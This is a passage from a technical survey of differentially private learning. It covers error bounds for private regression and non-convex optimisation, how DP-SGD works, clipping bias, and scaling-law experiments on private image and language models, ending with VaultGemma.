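Real data are often ill-conditioned, meaning they vary a lot in a few directions and very little in many others. If the variances follow a power law, the risk falls as a power of γ, and the exponent depends on the privacy level. Privacy then affects both how many records an analyst needs at the start and how quickly additional records reduce the risk.

Linear regression also shows how much the dataset size a theory requires depends on the question. *Adapting to noise tails in private linear regression* (2026) gives error bounds that apply once nε exceeds a multiple of d + log n, which for ten parameters can be a few dozen records if the multiple is small. Confidence intervals are more demanding. They usually rely on the estimate having an approximately normal distribution, and the paper establishes this only as n grows without end, with n much larger than

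(d/ε)^(2 + 2/ι) · (log n)^(1 + 2/ι)

under a Gaussian form of the privacy guarantee. The number ι is larger when extreme errors in the labels are rarer. For ten parameters at ε = 1, ignoring constants, n has to be well above 650 when ι is very large and well above 140,000 when ι = 2. An analyst with 1,000 records might therefore have a meaningful bound on the error of a private regression without having a justified confidence interval.

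### More parameters than records

The convex bounds get worse as parameters are added, yet Bombari and Mondelli prove that privacy can be free for a model with far more parameters than records. They study random features models, which are two-layer networks with a frozen random first layer. Training adjusts only the output layer, so with squared error the loss is convex. Let k be the number of inputs, such as the pixels in an image. If the model has enough parameters, the difference in population risk between private and non-private training is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

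k/(nε) + √(k/n) + √(n/k^(3/2)).

The number of parameters does not appear in the theorem. This is because the non-private model needs only about k records to learn what it can at this scale. Its test error then stays level until n approaches k^(3/2), and private training can use the extra records to average out its noise. The theorem therefore still requires many more records than inputs, so it does not help someone whose dataset is small relative to the number of inputs.

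In practice, the bound is also informative only when the input dimension k is very large. Its last term grows with n, so the bound is useful only when n is far above k and far below k^(3/2). For images of 784 pixels, that range runs from 784 to about 22,000 records. With ε = 1 and constants and logarithmic factors set to one, the bound never falls below about 1 in that range. Even without the privacy term, the other two terms add up to at least 2/k^(1/8), and reducing that to 0.1 would take an input with more than 25 billion numbers.

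An experiment suggests that the number of parameters can matter little at ordinary sizes too. Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer network privately on 50,000 MNIST images and varied its size from about 10,000 to about 10 million parameters, which increases √d by a factor of 32. Test accuracy rose until the network had about 100,000 parameters and then stayed level. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because 50,000 images is above k^(3/2) and they trained both layers, which makes the loss nonconvex.

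## Non-convex losses: what is proved and what is not

Theorists have proved accuracy guarantees for private training with non-convex losses, but most of these bound the size of the gradient at the released model, not the model's excess risk. A small gradient means that a small change to the parameters would hardly change the loss, but the loss can still be high.

### A zero gradient at a high loss

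Suppose a model has one parameter θ, between −3 and 2, and its average training loss is

F(θ) = (3θ⁴ + 4θ³ − 12θ² + 32)/32.

The slope is (3/8)·θ(θ − 1)(θ + 2), which is zero at three points.

| θ | Loss | Slope | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.84 | −4.5 | Falling |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | Global minimum |
| −1 | 0.59 | 0.75 | Rising |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Local maximum |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0 | Local minimum |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Rising |

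Gradient descent that starts at θ = 2 and takes small steps converges to θ = 1, where the excess risk is 0.84. An algorithm that guarantees a gradient below 0.05 could release θ = 1.04 and still meet its guarantee.

With a convex loss this cannot happen, because convexity implies

F(θ) − F(θ*) ≤ ‖∇F(θ)‖ · ‖θ − θ*‖,

where θ* is the best model. A gradient of length α then means an excess risk of at most αR, where R is the diameter of the allowed set.

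Theorists settle for small gradients because finding the global minimum is NP-hard in general, even without privacy (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025, *Improved Rates of Differentially Private Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*). No known algorithm can find it in reasonable time for every loss. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026), which proposes a private method for training across many devices, measures progress by the average squared gradient for the same reason. Some non-convex problems, such as filling in the missing entries of a matrix, avoid this difficulty because every local minimum is also a global one.

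### How short private training can make the gradient

A short calculation shows how accurate noisy gradient descent is on a non-convex loss. If the loss is β-smooth and the step size is 1/β, then on average one step satisfies

F(θ_{t+1}) ≤ F(θ_t) − ‖∇F(θ_t)‖²/(2β) + dσ²/(2β),

where σ² is the variance of the noise in each of the d coordinates. Apart from the noise term, a long gradient forces the loss to fall, and the loss can fall by at most F₀, the excess risk at the starting point. Adding up T steps therefore gives

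average of ‖∇F(θ_t)‖² ≤ 2βF₀/T + dσ².

More steps reduce the first term but require more noise. With the same σ² as in the convex proof, the best choice of T gives

8L√(βF₀) · √(d log(1/δ))/(nε).

The ratio √d/(nε), which limits excess risk in the convex case, here limits the squared length of the gradient, so the length itself falls only as 1/√n. Wang and colleagues proved a bound of this order for an algorithm that releases the model from a randomly chosen step.

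Five years later, Arora, Bassily and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Rates of Convergence to Stationary Points in Differentially Private Optimization*, found a way to add less noise. Their algorithm computes a fresh noisy gradient only every so often. In between, it estimates how much the gradient has changed since the previous step and adds that change to its running estimate. Smoothness means that one record's gradient changes by at most β times the length of the step, so short steps need little noise. The expected gradient on the training data is then of order

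(√(F₀βL) · √(d log(1/δ))/(nε))^(2/3) + L√(d log(1/δ))/(nε),

and the first term is usually the larger. The theorem requires n to be at least about √d/ε.

A small gradient on the training records does not guarantee a small gradient on the population, even if the algorithm is stable. Arora and colleagues therefore use each record only once, and they obtain a population gradient with norm of order 1/n^(1/3) + (√d/(nε))^(1/2).

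They also prove a lower bound of order L·min(1, √(d log(1/δ))/(nε)). The proof uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic near its minimum and linear farther out. This loss is minimized at the average of the records, so a model with a very small gradient would reveal that average more accurately than a private algorithm can, by a fingerprinting argument. Because the Huber loss is convex, the bound doesn't capture any added difficulty from non-convexity.

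The table shows the three rates for a model with a million parameters at ε = 1, with L and all other constants set to one and logarithmic factors left out. With L = 1, the norm of any gradient is at most 1.

| Records n | Training gradient, upper bound | Population gradient, upper bound | Training gradient, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Over 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
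| 100,000 | 0.046 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.0010 |

With 1,000 records, the bounds are vacuous. With 100,000, the training bound is about 0.05, or 0.12 with the factor log(1/δ) included at δ = 10⁻⁷. The training bound becomes informative at about √d/ε records, as it does for convex losses, but falls more slowly above that size. According to the upper bound, a million records are enough to reduce the training gradient to 0.01, while the lower bound does not rule out doing so with 100,000.

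The theory also covers small datasets if the model is small. For ten parameters and 1,000 records, the same formulas give 0.022 on the training data and 0.16 on the population.

Generalised linear models can have non-convex losses too, for example in regression methods that limit the influence of outliers. As in the convex case, the number of parameters need not matter. Arora and colleagues again compress the features at random and obtain a population gradient of order

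1/√n + min((√r/(nε))^(2/3), 1/(nε)^(2/5)),

where r is the rank of the data. With 1,000 records at ε = 1, this is at most about 0.095, even with a million features.

### Avoiding saddle points

A zero gradient can also occur at a local maximum or at a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Second-order guarantees exclude these points by also limiting the curvature. A model is an α-second-order stationary point if its gradient has norm at most α and the loss curves downward by at most √(ρα) in any direction, where ρ limits how fast the curvature changes.

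In the one-parameter example, ρ = 6, so at α = 0.05 the curvature must be at least −0.55. This rules out the local maximum at θ = 0, where the curvature is −0.75, but not the poor local minimum at θ = 1, where it is 1.125. The guarantee therefore still allows an excess risk of 0.84.

Avoiding saddle points need not worsen the rate on the training data. *Private (Stochastic) Non-Convex Optimization Revisited* (Ganesh, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that reaches a second-order stationary point with α of order (√d/(nε))^(2/3). The algorithm computes a fresh gradient whenever the model has moved too far since the last one, and random noise pushes the model off saddle points. The proof shows only that at least one of the visited models is a second-order stationary point, so a second private procedure checks their gradients and curvatures to find it.

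On the population, they reported a rate of 1/n^(1/3) + (√d/(nε))^(3/7). *Second-Order Convergence in Private Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) identified an error in the proof, which treated gradients estimated from a sample as exact. The paper proved a rate for a different algorithm, with the exponent 2/5 in place of 3/7. For a million parameters and 100,000 records at ε = 1, the correction raises the bound from 0.16 to 0.18. According to a comparison in *Finding Differentially Private Second Order Stationary Points in Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2026), another algorithm, by Liu and Talwar, has an exponent of 1/2. That lowers the bound to 0.12, the same as without the curvature condition.

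### Losses without poor stationary points

A bound on the gradient becomes a bound on excess risk if the loss has no poor stationary points. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition ensures this. It requires that, for some μ > 0 and every θ,

‖∇F(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(F(θ) − F*),

where F* is the lowest possible loss. The excess risk is then at most ‖∇F(θ)‖²/(2μ), and a gradient of zero means a global minimum. The example with three stationary points violates the condition at θ = 1. The loss θ² + 3 sin²θ satisfies it with μ = 0.17, although its graph is wavy and not convex, because its slope is zero only at θ = 0.

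The condition also makes noisy gradient descent converge quickly. Substituting it into the inequality for a single step gives

F(θ_{t+1}) − F* ≤ (1 − μ/β)(F(θ_t) − F*) + dσ²/(2β).

Apart from the noise, each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining excess risk. The number of steps therefore has to grow only as log n, and the privacy budget covers few releases. Wang and colleagues obtain an expected excess empirical risk of order

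L²d log²(n) log(1/δ)/(n²ε²),

if β and μ are constants. Except for logarithmic factors, this is the rate for strongly convex losses. With L = ε = 1 and the other constants and logarithms left out, a million parameters and 100,000 records give 0.0001. With 1,000 records the bound is 1, so it is vacuous if no loss exceeds 1.

In this derivation, the bound grows as 1/μ², because the number of steps and the excess risk that a given amount of noise causes each grow as 1/μ. A loss with μ = 0.01 has a bound 10,000 times as large as one with μ = 1.

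Lowy, Ullman and Wright (2024) say in *How to Make the Gradients Small Privately* that neural networks with more parameters than records often satisfy a generalised version of the condition. The private guarantee they use requires the condition to hold throughout a ball around the starting point, not for all parameter values. The ball's size depends on the initial excess risk. Before using the bound, an analyst would have to know that the condition holds in that ball for their network and dataset, and with what constant.

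Almost the same proof as for convex losses works under a different condition, called quasar-convexity. Convexity makes the inner product of the gradient with θ − θ* at least as large as the excess risk. Under quasar-convexity, it must be at least q times the excess risk, for some q between 0 and 1, so descent steps still tend to bring the model closer to θ*. Lowy and colleagues show that the excess risk is of order LR√(d log(1/δ))/(qεn), where R is now a cap on the initial distance to θ*. They release the model from a random step instead of averaging the models from all steps, because averaging could raise the loss. Some problems in training recurrent networks, which process sequences, have quasar-convex losses.

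### Searching a grid of models

The exponential mechanism limits excess risk not only for convex losses but for any Lipschitz loss on a bounded set, however many poor local minima it has. In the version that Lowy and colleagues describe, the analyst first lays a fine grid over the allowed set, so that every allowed model is within Rd/(εn) of a grid point. The algorithm then computes the average loss of every model on the grid and picks one with a probability proportional to

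exp(−εnF(θ)/(4LR)).

The privacy proof doesn't require the loss to be convex. Replacing one record changes the difference between two models' average losses by at most 2LR/n. After removing any change common to all models, this changes each model's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The sum of the weights also changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so no probability changes by more than a factor of e^ε.

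**Accuracy.** Raising a model's loss by a multiplies its weight by exp(−εna/(4LR)). The algorithm may still choose a bad model if there are enough of them. If the grid has N points, choosing a model with loss at least a above the minimum becomes unlikely once a is well above 4LR·ln(N)/(εn). A sufficiently fine grid needs at most (2εn/d)^d points, so ln(N) is at most d·ln(2εn/d). The excess risk is therefore of order LRd/(εn), up to a logarithmic factor.

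For ten parameters, 1,000 records and L = R = ε = 1, the bound with all constants included is an excess risk of at most 0.24 with 95% probability. A non-convex model can therefore have a meaningful guarantee relative to its global minimum with only 1,000 records. But the calculation allows for a grid of 10²³ models, which would take about three million years to evaluate at a billion models per second.

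Larger models also need far more data for the bound to be informative. Even without constants, the bound is vacuous when d exceeds εn. With constants, it drops below 1 at about 175 records for a model with ten parameters and at about 16 million records for one with a million parameters.

Ganesh, Thakurta and Upadhyay (2022), in *Differentially Private Sampling from Rashomon Sets, and the Universality of Langevin Diffusion*, show that for general non-convex losses, no algorithm can improve the rate d/(εn) by more than logarithmic factors, even with a positive δ. For convex losses, a positive δ reduces the d in this rate to √d. Ignoring constants, at ε = 1, a worst-case guarantee for a model with a million parameters therefore needs about a million records if the loss may be non-convex and about 1,000 if it is convex.

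A non-convex loss can have many separate local minima. The number that can fit in a d-dimensional ball grows exponentially with d, and the records determine which is lowest. Finding the lowest one privately is then as hard as privately choosing the best of exponentially many options, and the error of such a choice grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

Non-convexity can also increase the sampling error. Ganesh, Liu and colleagues prove that the best possible excess population risk for non-convex losses is of order d/(εn) + √(d/n), up to logarithms. For convex losses, the sampling term is only of order 1/√n.

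If the algorithm has to run in polynomial time, the known guarantees are very weak. Ganesh, Liu and colleagues obtain a bound of order

LRd · log log n · √log(1/δ) / (ε log(nd)),

for ε below 1/2. With ten parameters, going from a thousand records to a million lowers it by only 22%. With L = R = 1, it is above 1 at both sizes, even with the unknown constant set to one.

### The open gap in the gradient rates

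For the gradient on the training data, the upper bound has an exponent of 2/3 and the lower bound an exponent of 1. Arora and colleagues explain informally why the upper bound is hard to improve. An algorithm that uses G noisy gradients has to divide its privacy budget among them, so the error in each grows as √G. Combined with known limits on optimisation with inaccurate gradients, this gives an exponent of 2/3 for any G. The main alternatives to noisy gradients rely on convexity.

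Lowy and colleagues partly avoid this obstacle with a better starting point. The 2/3 bound contains F₀, the excess risk at the start, so they spend half the privacy budget on the exponential mechanism and use its output as the starting point for noisy gradient training. This reduces F₀ to about d/(εn), and the gradient bound becomes

d^(2/3)/(εn),

up to constants and logarithms. It is better than the earlier bound when d is below εn. For 1,000 parameters and 100,000 records at ε = 1, it lowers the bound from 0.0046 to 0.0010, against a lower bound of 0.0003. For a million parameters and the same number of records, it gives 0.1, which is worse than the earlier 0.046.

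The first stage is too slow to run, so Lowy and colleagues replaced it with noisy gradient descent in their experiments, which used a synthetic non-convex loss with 100 records and 100 parameters. The two-stage method reached smaller gradients than either stage alone when ε was at most 1, but made little difference at ε = 2 or 4.

They believe that some algorithm can match the lower bound, but that it would have to be fundamentally different from theirs. Lowy and Liu still described the optimal non-convex rates as unknown in *Differentially Private Bilevel Optimization* (2025). In February 2026, the comparison by Xu and colleagues listed the 2/3 rate as the best for training data, without mentioning the improvement for small d.

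### Neural networks

For a neural network, a bound on the gradient does not show which minimum training reaches. In the one-parameter example, gradient descent ends at θ = −2 if it starts at −3 and at θ = 1 if it starts at 2, and the gradient is zero at both points. A large network can have many minima, including several that fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for new inputs, and the theorems do not distinguish among them.

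The theorems also assume that the loss is smooth and that noise is the only change to the gradients. In practice, analysts also clip gradients, which can change the direction of their average. The non-convex theorem in *DP-FedSOFIM* accounts for clipping. It shows that training reaches a region where gradients are small, but not that the loss there is low. The size of the region depends on both the noise and the distortion from clipping.

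A small gradient does not guarantee accurate classification either. A network with three layers of weights, tanh units and no bias terms gives the same output for every input when all its weights are zero, so it is right half the time on two equally common categories. The output stays the same as long as any one layer's weights are all zero, so changing one or two layers has no effect. The gradient and curvature of the loss are therefore both exactly zero, which makes the all-zero network a second-order stationary point on any dataset of any size.

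## Neural networks trained from scratch on private data

Most of what researchers know about the accuracy of private neural networks comes from experiments, almost all of which use DP-SGD. DP-SGD modifies noisy gradient descent by working on random batches of records and clipping each record's gradient. The clipping is needed because a network has no usable Lipschitz constant.

### DP-SGD step by step

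The analyst chooses a batch size B, a clipping threshold C, a noise multiplier σ and a number of steps T. Each step then runs as follows:

1. Draw a random batch. In the version that most privacy calculations assume, each of the n records enters the batch independently with probability B/n, so the batch holds B records on average.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
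3. Shrink every gradient longer than C to length C, keeping its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and divide by B.
5. Update the parameters with this noisy average, either directly or through an optimiser such as Adam.

Morsbach, Reubold and Strufe (2024) explain in *R+R* that ε depends on the batch size, the noise multiplier, the number of passes over the data and n, but not on C or the architecture. An analyst can calculate ε before training starts. In practice, analysts usually fix ε first and use accounting software to find the smallest σ that meets it.

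Published values of ε are sometimes too low. Most training software shuffles the records once per pass and cuts them into fixed batches, which is faster than independent sampling but can give a weaker privacy guarantee. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, point out that most implementations train this way but report the ε for independent sampling.

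### Clipping bias

Clipping distorts training even without noise. Suppose nine patients have hospital bills of $1,000 and a tenth patient has a bill of $11,000. A model with one parameter θ predicts the bill, in thousands of dollars, with loss ½(θ − x)². The best θ is the mean, 2. At that point nine gradients equal 1 and the tenth equals −9, so they sum to zero.

With C = 1, the tenth gradient shrinks to −1. The average gradient at θ = 2 is now 0.8 instead of 0, so training lowers θ until 9(θ − 1) = 1, at θ = 1.11. The excess empirical risk is 0.40, and the model underestimates the average bill by almost half.

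Ten thousand patients with the same mix of bills would lead to the same θ, so more data does not remove the bias by itself. But it lets the analyst use a higher threshold C, because the noise is proportional to C and a larger dataset needs less noise for each unit of C. In the example, raising C from 1 to 9 removes the bias but makes the noise nine times as large.

In a network with many parameters, clipping can also change the average gradient's direction, because it shrinks long gradients and leaves short ones alone. Low clipping thresholds still work well in practice if the analyst adjusts the learning rate to match. If nearly every gradient is longer than the threshold C, then halving C and doubling the learning rate leaves the updates unchanged. Morsbach and colleagues tested 3,822 combinations of settings on six datasets and confirmed that the clipping threshold and learning rate depend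 on each other. Together, these two mattered much more than the other settings. Claims about the best batch size and number of passes over the data did not replicate consistently.

Bao, Bauer and Bindschaedler (2022), in *On the Importance of Architecture and Feature Selection*, found that DP-SGD sometimes predicted better than ordinary training when ε was too large to protect anyone, and they attributed the improvement to clipping.

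### How dataset size sets the noise

Dataset size enters DP-SGD through the sampling rate B/n. Suppose a step would be ε₀-differentially private if every record took part. If each record takes part with probability B/n, the step's privacy loss falls to

ln(1 + (B/n)(e^ε₀ − 1)).

With ε₀ = 1 and batches of 250, the privacy budget used per step is 0.017 for 25,000 records and 0.159 for 2,500, about nine times as much.

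Over a whole training run with a noise multiplier well above 1, the total ε is roughly proportional to

B√T / (nσ).

At a fixed batch size, a dataset a tenth as large therefore needs ten times the noise multiplier or a hundredth of the steps. Both hurt accuracy, because more noise makes each update less reliable and fewer steps may end training before the network has learned much.

The noise multiplier alone doesn't predict accuracy well, because step 4 divides the noise by B. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the noise-batch ratio, which is the standard deviation of the noise in the average gradient, or σ/B when C = 1. For a given number of steps T, this ratio is lowest when every batch contains all n records, and it then equals √T/(ρn). Here ρ is the measure from zero-concentrated differential privacy, about 0.17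 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷.

The table applies this formula to 1,000 steps on a network with a million parameters. The last column is the typical length of the whole noise vector, which is the ratio multiplied by √d = 1,000. The average clipped gradient has a length of at most 1.

| Records n | Lowest noise-batch ratio | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 18 |
| 100,000 | 0.0018 | 1.8 |
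| 1,000,000 | 0.00018 | 0.18 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.000018 | 0.018 |

A network can still learn when the noise has a larger norm than the gradient. The noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels out, while the gradients tend to add up. This works only if the steps are small, so training needs either many steps or a problem that the network can learn quickly.

### Why larger batches stop helping

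Using all the records at every step usually takes too much computation and is often unnecessary. With small batches, σ is already close to the lowest value that gives any useful privacy. Doubling the batch size B then requires little extra noise, so the noise-batch ratio falls by almost half. With large batches, σ has to double whenever B doubles, so the ratio stays the same while the computation doubles.

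According to McKenna and colleagues, the change occurs at a batch size of roughly

n√(ε/T).

For 10,000 steps at ε = 1, the largest useful batch is 100,000 records for a dataset of ten million, but only 1,000 for a dataset of 100,000. Larger batches therefore stop helping sooner on a small dataset, and extra computing power cannot make up for the missing records.

The best batch sizes in their results follow the formula closely at ε = 4. For 100,000 people, the formula gives 4,700 and the best batch size was 4,100. For 100 million people, the formula gives 900,000 and the best was 880,000. For a billion people, the formula gives 6 million, but the best was still 880,000 because noise was no longer the main obstacle.

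Ertan and van Dijk prove how little a larger dataset reduces the noise multiplier if the batch size stays fixed. They consider one pass over shuffled data in M steps, so M = n/B. An attacker who knows a person's gradient can measure how far each of the M noisy updates lies in that gradient's direction. In units of the noise, one measurement is shifted by 1/σ and the others are pure noise. The largest of M noise values is typically about √(2 ln M), so a bigger shift stands out. Hiding it requires

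σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M).

This floor is 0.29 for M = 390 steps, the number needed to go through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 once in batches of 128. It is 0.17 for 23 million steps, or about 5.8 billion images in batches of 256. Almost 60,000 times as many steps therefore lower the floor by only about 40%. Because the bound applies to the noise multiplier and not to the noise-batch ratio, an owner of a very large dataset can still reduce the ratio by using larger batches.

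The theorem also rules out less than its threshold suggests. At M = 390, noise below the floor lets an attacker reduce the sum of the false positive and false negative rates to 0.56, compared with 1 for random guessing. This rules out an ε below 0.95 but not an ε of 2. Training normally takes many passes, which weakens privacy further. Ertan and van Dijk report that accounting software then gives an ε far above 10 at this noise level.

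They also measured accuracy at the floor. ResNet-18, a standard image network, reached 82.2% on CIFAR-10 after 25 passes without privacy and 43.4% with DP-SGD at σ = 0.29. For a text classifier with 136 million parameters, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 82.6%. These losses are not inevitable, because all the settings except the clipping threshold were the ones that worked best without privacy. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so with batches of only 128, the noise was more than seven times as long as the longest possible average gradient.

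Above the floor, a larger dataset improves privacy at a fixed batch size. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (Ertan, 2026) derives exact formulas for a closely related sampling scheme when σ is at least √(3/ln M), about 2.4 times the floor. With that much noise, the best attack after E passes beats random guessing by at most order E/√M.

### Experiments on images

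Bao and colleagues measured how much privacy budget was needed to reach a fixed accuracy at different dataset sizes. They trained networks on MNIST digits with DP-SGD, stopped each run when validation accuracy reached 85%, and recorded the accumulated ε. The training sets ranged from 10,000 to a million images, and they repeated each run ten times. They kept batch size and noise fixed, so a larger training set meant a lower sampling rate and a smaller ε for each step.

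At ε = 1, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units needed 13,574 images. A larger network with three hidden layers needed 19,145, or 41% more. The difference between the two networks disappeared above about 500,000 images.

For the smaller network, Bao and colleagues fitted the curve

ε = ln(1.1 + 8,922/n),

which has the same form as the formula for a single step on a random batch. The shape is more reliable than the constants, since the curve gives ε = 0.56 at 13,574 images instead of the reported 1. On this curve, ε falls steeply while n is small and then levels off at about 0.1.

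MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so Bao and colleagues drew every training set with replacement. The set of a million contains each image about 17 times, and the privacy guarantee at its ε covers only one copy of an image, not all of them together. For sets larger than 60,000, the experiment therefore shows how the privacy calculation changes with n, but not how much a network gains from new data.

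Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, added mostly new images to the training data. They first compared two private models on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3. A convolutional network trained on raw pixels reached 59.2% accuracy, while a linear model reached 67.0% using features from a ScatterNet, a fixed set of filters that responds to edges and textures. The filters aren't learned from the data, so they use none of the privacy budget. Without privacy, networks trained on pixels do better than models that use these features.

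To find out how much data the network would need to overtake the handcrafted features, they added up to 500,000 similar images to CIFAR-10 and trained on sets of 10,000 to 550,000 images, still at ε = 3. The network needed about ten times as many images as the original dataset. The privacy guarantee may be slightly overstated, because a model trained on CIFAR-10 labeled the extra images.

On MNIST, the linear model on ScatterNet features was more accurate under differential privacy than the network, even though it had more parameters (40,000 versus 26,000), so parameter count did not explain the result. Tramèr and Boneh attributed the difference to how fast the models learn. Noise forces DP-SGD to take small steps, and with small steps the network learned slowly even without noise. More data allows more steps at the same ε and noise level, so models that learn slowly benefit most from it.

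Their accuracy figures are now mainly of historical interest, because later researchers found much better settings for DP-SGD. But private training from scratch still lost a lot of accuracy, even on larger image collections. In *Differentially Private Representation Learning via Image Captioning*, Sander, Yu and colleagues (2024) report that the best private result on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images, was 39.2% at ε = 8, compared with 88% for non-private training.

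Sander and colleagues used far more data, 233 million captioned images from the web. They privately trained a network to write the captions, then tested how useful its internal representations of images were for other tasks. In one test, they trained a linear classifier on ten labelled images from each ImageNet category. They also repeated the private training on 10% and 1% of the dataset, keeping ε at 8, the noise multiplier at 0.728 and the number of steps at 5,708, and reducing the batch size in proportion to the data.

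| Image-caption pairs | Batch size | Noise-batch ratio (C = 1) | ImageNet accuracy with ten labels per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 233 million | 1.3 million | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 31.8% |
| 23 million | 130,000 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 13.3% |
| 2.3 million | 13,000 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.1% |

Reducing ε from 8 to 1 on the full dataset, with a quarter of the steps, lowered accuracy less, to 19.9%. Without privacy, the full dataset gave 57.9%. Sander and colleagues did not train non-private models on the smaller datasets, so it is unclear how much of the fall from 31.8% to 8.1% comes from privacy noise and how much from having fewer images.

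The accuracy loss also depended on the task. On a test where models choose the caption with its words in the right order, and guessing scores 20%, the private models scored 86.6% when trained on all the data and 79.5% when trained on 1% of it. The non-private model scored 87.0%.

Sander and colleagues first trained these models on computer-generated textures, which contain no personal data. Compared with starting from random parameters, this raised accuracy by more than 24 percentage points in a test that used all of ImageNet's labels.

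### Scaling laws for language models

McKenna and colleagues systematically studied how dataset size, privacy and computing power interact. They trained BERT models, which predict missing words, on a corpus of about 3.3 billion words. The models had 4.5 million to 778 million parameters. Each person contributed one sequence of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

They trained each network at 18 noise-batch ratios and without noise, for up to 128,000 steps, instead of training a separate model for each dataset size. They used the smoothed results to build a function that predicts the loss from the number of parameters, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio. For any n, ε and computing budget, they could then list the possible training plans, use privacy accounting software to find each plan's noise-batch ratio, and look up the predicted loss.

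The table gives the lowest predicted loss at δ = 10⁻⁸, with enough computing power that more would hardly help. The last column is the difference between ε = 1 and ε = 64.

| People | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 | 2.65 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 | 3.07 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 | 2.07 |
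| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 | 1.03 |
| 1 billion | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.22 | 1.20 | 0.16 |

The loss is cross-entropy, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of 6.65 corresponds to choosing evenly among about 770 tokens, and a loss of 1.23 to choosing evenly among about 3.4 tokens. At ε = 4, increasing the dataset from 100,000 people to a million lowers the loss by 2.03, while increasing it from 100 million to a billion lowers the loss by 0.43.

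Increasing the number of people tenfold reduces the loss about as much as increasing ε sixteenfold. The loss is 4.62 with a million people at ε = 4, and 4.63 with 100,000 people at ε = 64. Roughly the same tradeoff holds at every size up to a billion people.

Once ε is large, the noise that an analyst must add falls more slowly than 1/ε. With large batches, it is proportional to 1/(ρn). At δ = 10⁻⁸, raising ε from 4 to 64 multiplies ρ by about 11, which is close to the effect of having ten times as many people. The convex bounds would suggest that a tenfold increase in ε is enough for this, since n and ε appear in them only as the product εn.

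Tightening the guarantee from ε = 64 to ε = 1 raises the loss more for a million people than for 100,000, but the increase then shrinks, to 0.16 for a billion. With 100,000 people, the loss is 4.63 even at ε = 64, so a looser guarantee is not enough to produce a good model. With a million, ε = 64 gives a fairly good model and ε = 1 a poor one. With a billion, all four models have losses close to the best that the study predicts.

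Small datasets also limit how much computation can improve a private model. At ε = 4, more computation stops helping after about 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations with data from 100,000 people, and after about 4 × 10²² with data from 100 million. Without privacy, a developer can normally keep improving a model by using more computation.

The study isolates the effect of noise by using dataset size only in the privacy accounting. Every network trained for slightly less than one pass over the same large corpus. The training plan for 100,000 people at ε = 4 would use each person's sequence about 74 times, but the networks trained on fresh text throughout. A real dataset of that size would contain less varied text, and a network could overfit to it. McKenna and colleagues say their setup best represents a fixed number of people who each supply an endless stream of text.

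The true losses for small datasets are therefore probably higher than those in the table. The gap in loss between private and non-private models is not necessarily larger, because a non-private model trained on the same few texts would also overfit, possibly more.

The method also assumes that the noise-batch ratio captures nearly all the effect of batch size. McKenna and colleagues tested this by changing the real batch size while holding the ratio fixed. At a ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, a small model's final loss was 3.59 with batches of 128 and 4.06 with batches of 8,192. They ruled out several explanations, including the learning rate, but did not find the cause. Batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave similar results, which gives some support to predictions about very large batches.

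### How large a network the data can support

Theory suggests that larger networks should lose more accuracy under differential privacy, since DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter. Experiments on small datasets often show this pattern. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2.34, Bao and colleagues found that a network with 20,000 parameters reached 43.7% accuracy and one with 637,000 reached 40.1%. Without privacy, the larger network was more accurate by almost 12 percentage points.

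The same pattern held for input features. With 191 patients from a breast cancer dataset and ε of at most 1, the best logistic regression used only one of the 43 available features.

Sander and colleagues, however, found that a larger network was more accurate when trained on 233 million image-caption pairs. Increasing the image-processing part of the network from 22 million to 407 million parameters raised the ten-label ImageNet accuracy from 25.2% to 34.0%, with ε still at 8.

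The scaling laws reconcile these findings, because the best model size depends on the size of the dataset. At ε = 4, the best language model has 4.6 million parameters with data from 100,000 people, 49 million with data from ten million people and 330 million with data from 100 million people. Private models should still be much smaller than non-private ones. With 10²² training operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with ten billion without privacy. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model well would require data from about a billion people at an ε of about 10.

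An analyst who wants a large architecture can train only part of it. Bao and colleagues trained the last two layers of an MNIST network and left the earlier layers at their random starting values. At ε = 0.34, this raised accuracy from 51.3% to 73.1%. At ε = 2.11, training every layer gave higher accuracy, 90.1% compared with 84.3%.

### VaultGemma

Google used an extended version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest model with public weights yet trained privately from scratch. The training data held 13 trillion tokens, cut into sequences of 1,024. Training took 100,000 steps, with batches of about 518,000 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.61. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

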